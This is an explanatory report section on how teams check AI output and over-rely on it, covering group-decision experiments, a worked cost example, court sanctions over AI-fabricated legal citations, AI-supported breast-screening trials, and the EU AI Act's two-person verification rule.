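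This rule takes time, because three people will also raise more mistaken objections than one. It works best when the group can quickly check the answer against a source. If the AI has predicted whether someone will reoffend, the group can't look up the answer, and the lone objector still has to persuade the others.

### Showing members where they differ

When three team members have each written verdicts on ten claims, they need an easy way to find where they disagree. *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes group awareness tools, which show differences between members without telling the group what to do about them. For example, a chart can show how well each student in a project group says they understand each topic, and the students can use it to decide for themselves what to discuss.

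Zhao and colleagues propose adding an AI that reads the group's discussion and shades the chart darker where members' stated knowledge matches what they said, and lighter where it doesn't. Moving the cursor over a lighter part would show the AI's confidence and the remarks it relied on, so that members could judge its assessment. Without those remarks, the group might over-rely on this AI too.

This display is a proposal with no test results. For checking a report, a spreadsheet with a column for each person's verdicts would serve much the same purpose. Any such display shows full agreement when everyone has missed the same error, and the team could easily mistake that agreement for proof that the claim is true.

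### When extra questions get in the way

Procedures that bring out more information do not always improve decisions. In *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) gave groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which each member held private facts. An AI in the chat either asked questions to draw out those facts, summarised and connected what people said, did both, or did not intervene.

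Groups whose AI did not intervene made the most accurate decisions. Questions from the AI got members to share more of their private facts but made decisions worse, apparently because members had more to keep track of and no help putting it together. Summaries alone improved the experience but not accuracy. Combining summaries with questions offset some of the harm from the questions.

Córdova and colleagues found the opposite in a similar hiring task, where an AI facilitator helped groups choose correctly. Timing may partly explain the difference. After new messages, the facilitator rated how helpful it would be to send a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or a devil's advocate message. It sent one only if it scored above 70 out of 100 and nobody had written a new message in the meantime.

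Nearly everyone in the facilitated groups saw a summary, and most saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't show which helped. Neither experiment gave groups AI advice that could be wrong. Together, the two experiments suggest that a team should pair any procedure that raises more doubts with a way to resolve them, such as assigning someone to look up each disputed fact.

### A worked example: ten claims, two of them false

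Suppose a three-person team has to review an AI-written market report that contains ten factual claims, two of them false. The team doesn't know how many are false. It could meet for an hour to read and discuss the report. It could instead divide up the claims, have one person check each against its source, and then meet for half an hour to discuss the results. It could also have two people check each claim without seeing each other's findings, which would take more work.

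All the figures in this example are illustrative assumptions, not experimental results:

- An hour's open discussion catches each false claim 40% of the time and wrongly rejects 10% of true claims.
- Checking a claim against its source takes 15 minutes, catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones.
- Two people checking the same claim make independent mistakes.
- The half-hour meeting catches 20% of the false claims that the checkers missed, clears half of the true claims that they wrongly flagged, and makes no new mistakes.

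With one checker per claim, the team misses a false claim only if both the checker and the meeting miss it, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 76%. With two checkers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.3² × 0.8 ≈ 93%.

| | Open discussion | One checker per claim, then discussion | Two checkers per claim, then discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent checking | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Hours spent in the meeting, all three people | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
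| Total hours of staff time | 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| False claims found, out of 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Chance of finding both | 16% | 58% | 86% |
| True claims wrongly rejected, out of 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Dividing up the claims takes one more hour of staff time than open discussion and finds about 0.7 more false claims. The extra time explains only a little of the difference. If the team spent the same four staff hours on an 80-minute discussion and kept finding errors at the same rate, it would find about 1.0 of the two false claims. Adding a second checker takes another 2.5 hours and finds about 0.3 more false claims. That may be worthwhile if a false claim could lead to a lawsuit, but probably not for an internal memo.

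The 70% catch rate may be too high. If checkers caught only 44% of false claims, like the experts in *EduPanel*, one checker per claim and a meeting would find 1.1 of the two false claims. That is still more than the 0.8 found by open discussion, and the advantage would hold as long as each checker caught more than 25%. The advantage comes from opening the sources. If the open discussion also looked up every claim, it might catch as many errors, but with three people watching each search, the searches would take 7.5 hours of staff time before any discussion.

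Assigning claims also makes one named person responsible for each, so nobody can assume that a colleague has checked it. But if that person is careless, the others may never look at the claim. Asking each checker to paste in the source sentence that supports the claim would let the group quickly spot a missing or irrelevant source. Training that describes typical AI errors, like the training that helped Skitka's students, could help the group catch more of them.

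Dividing up the claims would not reveal what the AI left out. A report could pass all ten checks and still not mention that the company's largest competitor has just halved its prices. One person would need the separate job of listing what the report should cover, preferably before reading it.

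## What happens when professional teams check AI output?

Dividing an AI's claims among team members works only if someone opens the sources. In two recent American court cases, teams of experienced lawyers filed briefs containing false AI-generated citations that nobody on either team had looked up. Results have been better in breast screening, where radiologists with AI support found more cancers in several large studies. In a Swedish trial, they did not seem to miss more cancers, although most images had one human reader instead of two.

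The lawyers mostly assumed that a colleague had done the checking. Screening programmes decide in advance who will read each image and what happens when readers disagree.

### A brief that passed between two law firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* is a dispute over an insurance claim. In April 2025, two law firms representing the policyholder, Ellis George and K&L Gates, filed a ten-page brief arguing that a judge should inspect documents the insurer was withholding. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

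Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling the document dispute for the court, made the lawyers explain under oath how this had happened. Their statements, attached to the sanctions order (C.D. Cal., 2025), show how the citations passed from person to person.

| Date in April 2025 | Who had the citations | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | A senior partner at Ellis George, who wrote an outline with help from three AI tools | Did not verify the citations before sending them |
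| 9th to 11th | An associate at K&L Gates, who drafted the brief | The cases he had found himself, but not those in the outline |
| 12th | A partner at K&L Gates, who commented on the draft | The general argument |
| 13th and 14th | Ellis George, which finalised and filed the brief | No thorough check of citations |
| 14th, after a query from Wilner | Both firms | The two citations that Wilner had asked about |

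The senior partner was preparing for a trial due to start on the 14th. He did not tell his colleagues that he had used AI, and they did not ask. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and knew its standards, so he believed someone there had already checked the citations. The K&L Gates partner "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that Ellis George would check them before filing. The senior partner assumed somebody had checked them.

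No one had properly checked the outline's citations before they went to court. The errors were not hard to find. After Wilner ordered a full review, three of the lawyers went through every citation and listed the errors within three days.

The lawyers also missed a clear warning. Wilner emailed them on the afternoon of the 14th to say that he could not find two of the authorities. About two hours later they sent a revised brief that fixed those two but left about half a dozen other AI errors. The K&L Gates partner thought the problem was probably limited to the two citations and caused by trouble with the filing system. If he had known that the two citations came from an AI tool, he would have had good reason to suspect the rest of the outline. A team that labels AI material can trace an error to its source and recheck everything else from that source.

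Wilner wrote that the false authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he tried to read them. He threw out the briefs, refused the request about the documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the episode a "collective debacle" and did not penalise any individual lawyer.

### Five signatures and no check

A patent case shows the same failure in a larger team. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered two filings that five lawyers had signed in July 2025. One of them, who had more than 30 years' experience, had used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. He didn't check the results or tell the others that they came from ChatGPT. The main filing contained eleven passages with invented quotations, wrong citations or misdescribed cases.

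Two of the other signers, including the lead lawyer, had never read the filings. The most junior lawyer added exhibit numbers and corrected typos. He did not question the legal research of a much more senior colleague, and nobody expected him to.

The fifth lawyer practised locally and filed the documents for the out-of-state team. He received them on the day they were due and read them in full, but did not look up any of the cases because nothing seemed odd. Earlier in the same lawsuit, he had noticed an incomplete citation in a draft and corrected it. Careful reading is much less likely to catch an invented citation than an incomplete one, because an invented citation can be complete and correctly formatted.

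All five had strong reasons to feel accountable. Court rules require each person who signs a filing to make a reasonable check of the law it cites, and a signer can't pass that duty to a colleague. These rules allowed the court to punish the lawyers afterwards, but they didn't get anyone to look up the cases. One firm had also banned its staff from using AI to write court documents. Its lawyers cited the ban in their defence, but the man who used ChatGPT worked elsewhere.

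*Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge fined four lawyers. The drafter was fined $5,000 and the two who had not read the filings $3,000 each, which leaves $1,000 for the local lawyer. The court did not fine the junior lawyer, because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". It also told the drafter that promising never to use AI to find cases again was not enough, and ordered him to explain how his firm would verify its citations. The local lawyer's firm is writing a rule requiring local counsel to check every citation themselves.

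The other side's lawyers found the errors and gave the court a table of them. An opponent has an obvious reason to look for mistakes and gets credit for finding them, while a colleague doing a second check often gets none. In *Lacey* both sides filed on the same day, so the opponent had no chance to look for mistakes. Courts have begun to expect this kind of checking. According to the ABA Journal, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, which turned out to be fictional.

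These cases show how checking fails but not how often. The Kansas court mentions a database that had recorded 509 cases involving AI-fabricated citations by November 2025. Nobody knows how many briefs had a false citation that a colleague removed before filing, or how many had one that no one noticed. Without those figures, we can't tell from the 509 cases whether lawyers working in teams let through more AI errors than lawyers working alone.

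### Two radiologists and an AI

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague, and they recall the woman for more tests only if the suspicion remains.

AI could weaken this arrangement by giving both readers the same wrong idea. In the mammogram experiment described earlier (*Automation Bias in Mammography*), wrong AI suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced radiologists, who each worked alone.

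If two such radiologists saw the same suggestion and otherwise made independent mistakes, both would give a wrong rating 3% of the time when the suggestion was right (0.177²) and 30% of the time when it was wrong (0.545²). Two inexperienced readers would both give a wrong rating 64% of the time when the suggestion was wrong (0.802²).

Real programmes should do better than that, because a wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The figures still show why it matters whether the second reader sees the AI's result.

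### What happened in real screening programmes

The table gives results from three studies, with the figure for ordinary double reading first and the figure with AI second.

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | Danish programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes | No | No |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 → 6.4 | 5.7 → 6.7 | 7.0 → 8.2 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20 → 22 (interim result) | 38.3 → 37.4 | about 31 → 24 |
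| Radiologists' reading work | 44% less | Two readers throughout | 34% less |

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes the Danish results. The recall rates in the table come from dividing the number of cancers found by the share of recalled women who had cancer (7.0 ÷ 0.226 and 8.2 ÷ 0.336).

MASAI is the strongest of the three because it assigned women at random. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives its size as 105,915 women. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's summary of the trial, so the second reader of a high-risk examination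 was not independent of the AI.

About 90% of examinations went to a single reader and the rest to two, so each examination needed an average of 1.1 readings instead of two (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2), which cut the reading work by 45%. The recall rates come from an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, which *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

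Finding more cancers doesn't rule out over-reliance, because radiologists could still accept the AI's misses. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. These include cancers that the AI and every human reader missed, and some that grew later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay (2026) gives the interval cancer rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this 12% difference was not statistically significant.

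The trial is good evidence that a radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most women without missing more cancers. It can't show how much a second radiologist adds once AI is in use, because no group had two radiologists and AI for every examination.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, could not see the AI's results, so neither influenced the other's first judgement. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The AI alone found about 2% fewer than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing one radiologist with AI would halve the initial human readings.

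In the study, two radiologists plus the AI also did better than two radiologists alone. An AI can therefore work as a blinded second check. Hiding its results keeps radiologists from copying its mistakes, but they also can't use its marks to find something they overlooked.

### When only one reader sees the AI's result

The German study falls between these designs. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use software that displayed the AI's results. In 59% of the examinations in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the software, so the other did not see the AI's results.

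The software tagged examinations that looked clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a very suspicious examination normal, the software then showed an alert prompting a second look. Radiologists therefore formed their own opinion before seeing the alert.

In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 48% of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so about 38% of the recalled women had cancer. The other reader might have noticed some of those 204 cancers without the alert. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not following the AI automatically. Only later diagnoses could show how many of the rejected alerts were right.

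The examinations tagged "normal" are a better place to look for over-reliance, since a cancer in one of them is easy to miss. The AI also assessed examinations in the control group, but nobody saw the results, so the two groups can be roughly compared.

| Examinations that the AI judged normal | Tag available to at least one reader | Tag hidden from both |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
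| Sent for group discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists who could see the tags sent no fewer of these women for discussion or recall, but they found fewer cancers among them, as you would expect if a "normal" tag made people look less closely. However, the rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the two groups of examinations may have differed in other ways.

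Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Most of the tagged images were probably easy, so the shorter time does not prove carelessness. Eisemann and colleagues could not time readers in the control group, which would have helped to show whether easier images or carelessness explained the difference.

Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged "normal", but only 20 of them, or one in 95, had cancer. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the examinations with that tag, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group instead of 2.5% lower. The programme would have missed the cancers in those 20 women but still found 16.7% more cancers than the control group.

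The study's main results depend on statistical adjustment for which radiologists read each examination and what the AI predicted. Before adjustment, the groups were closer on cancers found (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000), and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 against 38.4). A check for bias remaining after adjustment found almost none. However, more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

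### Freelancers who ask the chatbot first

Freelancers who team up for a single project usually lack the fixed roles and the procedure for disagreements that screening has. For *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026), Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues held online workshops in 2024 with 27 freelancers from the job site Upwork, including eight developers and data professionals. The freelancers met in groups of four or five to discuss what was wrong with current AI tools and to design better ones, then continued the discussion on Slack for three months.

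Several professionals worried about over-reliance. One, who builds cloud systems, said he tried almost every new task in a chatbot before thinking about how to solve it. "I'm no longer relying on my own sense," he said. Another complained that some people "don't even check" what the AI gives them. A third thought freelancers who used AI were all producing the same content.

Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that AI may be displacing the joint reasoning that teams use to understand a problem. This is plausible, since AI advice also made people's choices more alike in experiments by Fügener and colleagues.

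However, that conclusion is the researchers' interpretation, and no participant described a team that had stopped reasoning together. The researchers also added bracketed explanations to many of the quotations, such as "freelancers collaborating" after "people". Without these additions, some of the remarks could equally be about people working alone. Participants were asked for problems with AI in the first part of each workshop, so complaints were bound to be common, and nobody counted errors.

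The freelancers wanted an "auxiliary" AI that people direct, and enough "productive friction" to keep the team talking. One thought a human should always make the final choice of whom to recruit for a joint bid, where a poor choice could lose everyone the contract.

Software teams have an advantage because they can run AI-written code as well as read it. A failed test is evidence independent of the AI, as is finding that a case is missing from a legal database. But a test can find only the kinds of fault its author thought of, and if the author and the reviewer both ask the same chatbot what to test, they may miss the same faults. Researchers could directly test whether a second reviewer catches more faults by planting known ones in AI-written code and giving it to either one reviewer or two.

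### Europe's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act requires two people to check one kind of AI output. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a security camera with a list of wanted people. An organisation must not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks an office door.

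The two-person requirement has a large exception. It does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so how widely the rule applies depends heavily on how often lawmakers use the exception.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest. Organisations should check the timetable now in force before assuming the rule binds them.

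The word "separately" suggests that each person must compare the faces themselves, and that signing off on a colleague's conclusion is not enough. But the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's conclusion. Both also start out knowing that the system has proposed a match.

A second checker can stop some of the false matches that the first confirms, but only by judging independently rather than simply agreeing. Requiring two confirmations also lets either checker block a correct match, so the rule increases under-reliance on the AI while reducing over-reliance. This trade-off is sensible when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest.

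The Act's preamble sets a low standard for proving that two people checked a match. It allows the system's operator to be one of the two checkers, and suggests that automatic log entries for both verifications could be enough. Those entries would show only that two people pressed a button, as the five signatures in Kansas showed only that five lawyers had lent their names. An organisation that wants stronger evidence could hide the first checker's verdict from the second, and occasionally insert a match it knows to be false to see whether either checker rejects it.
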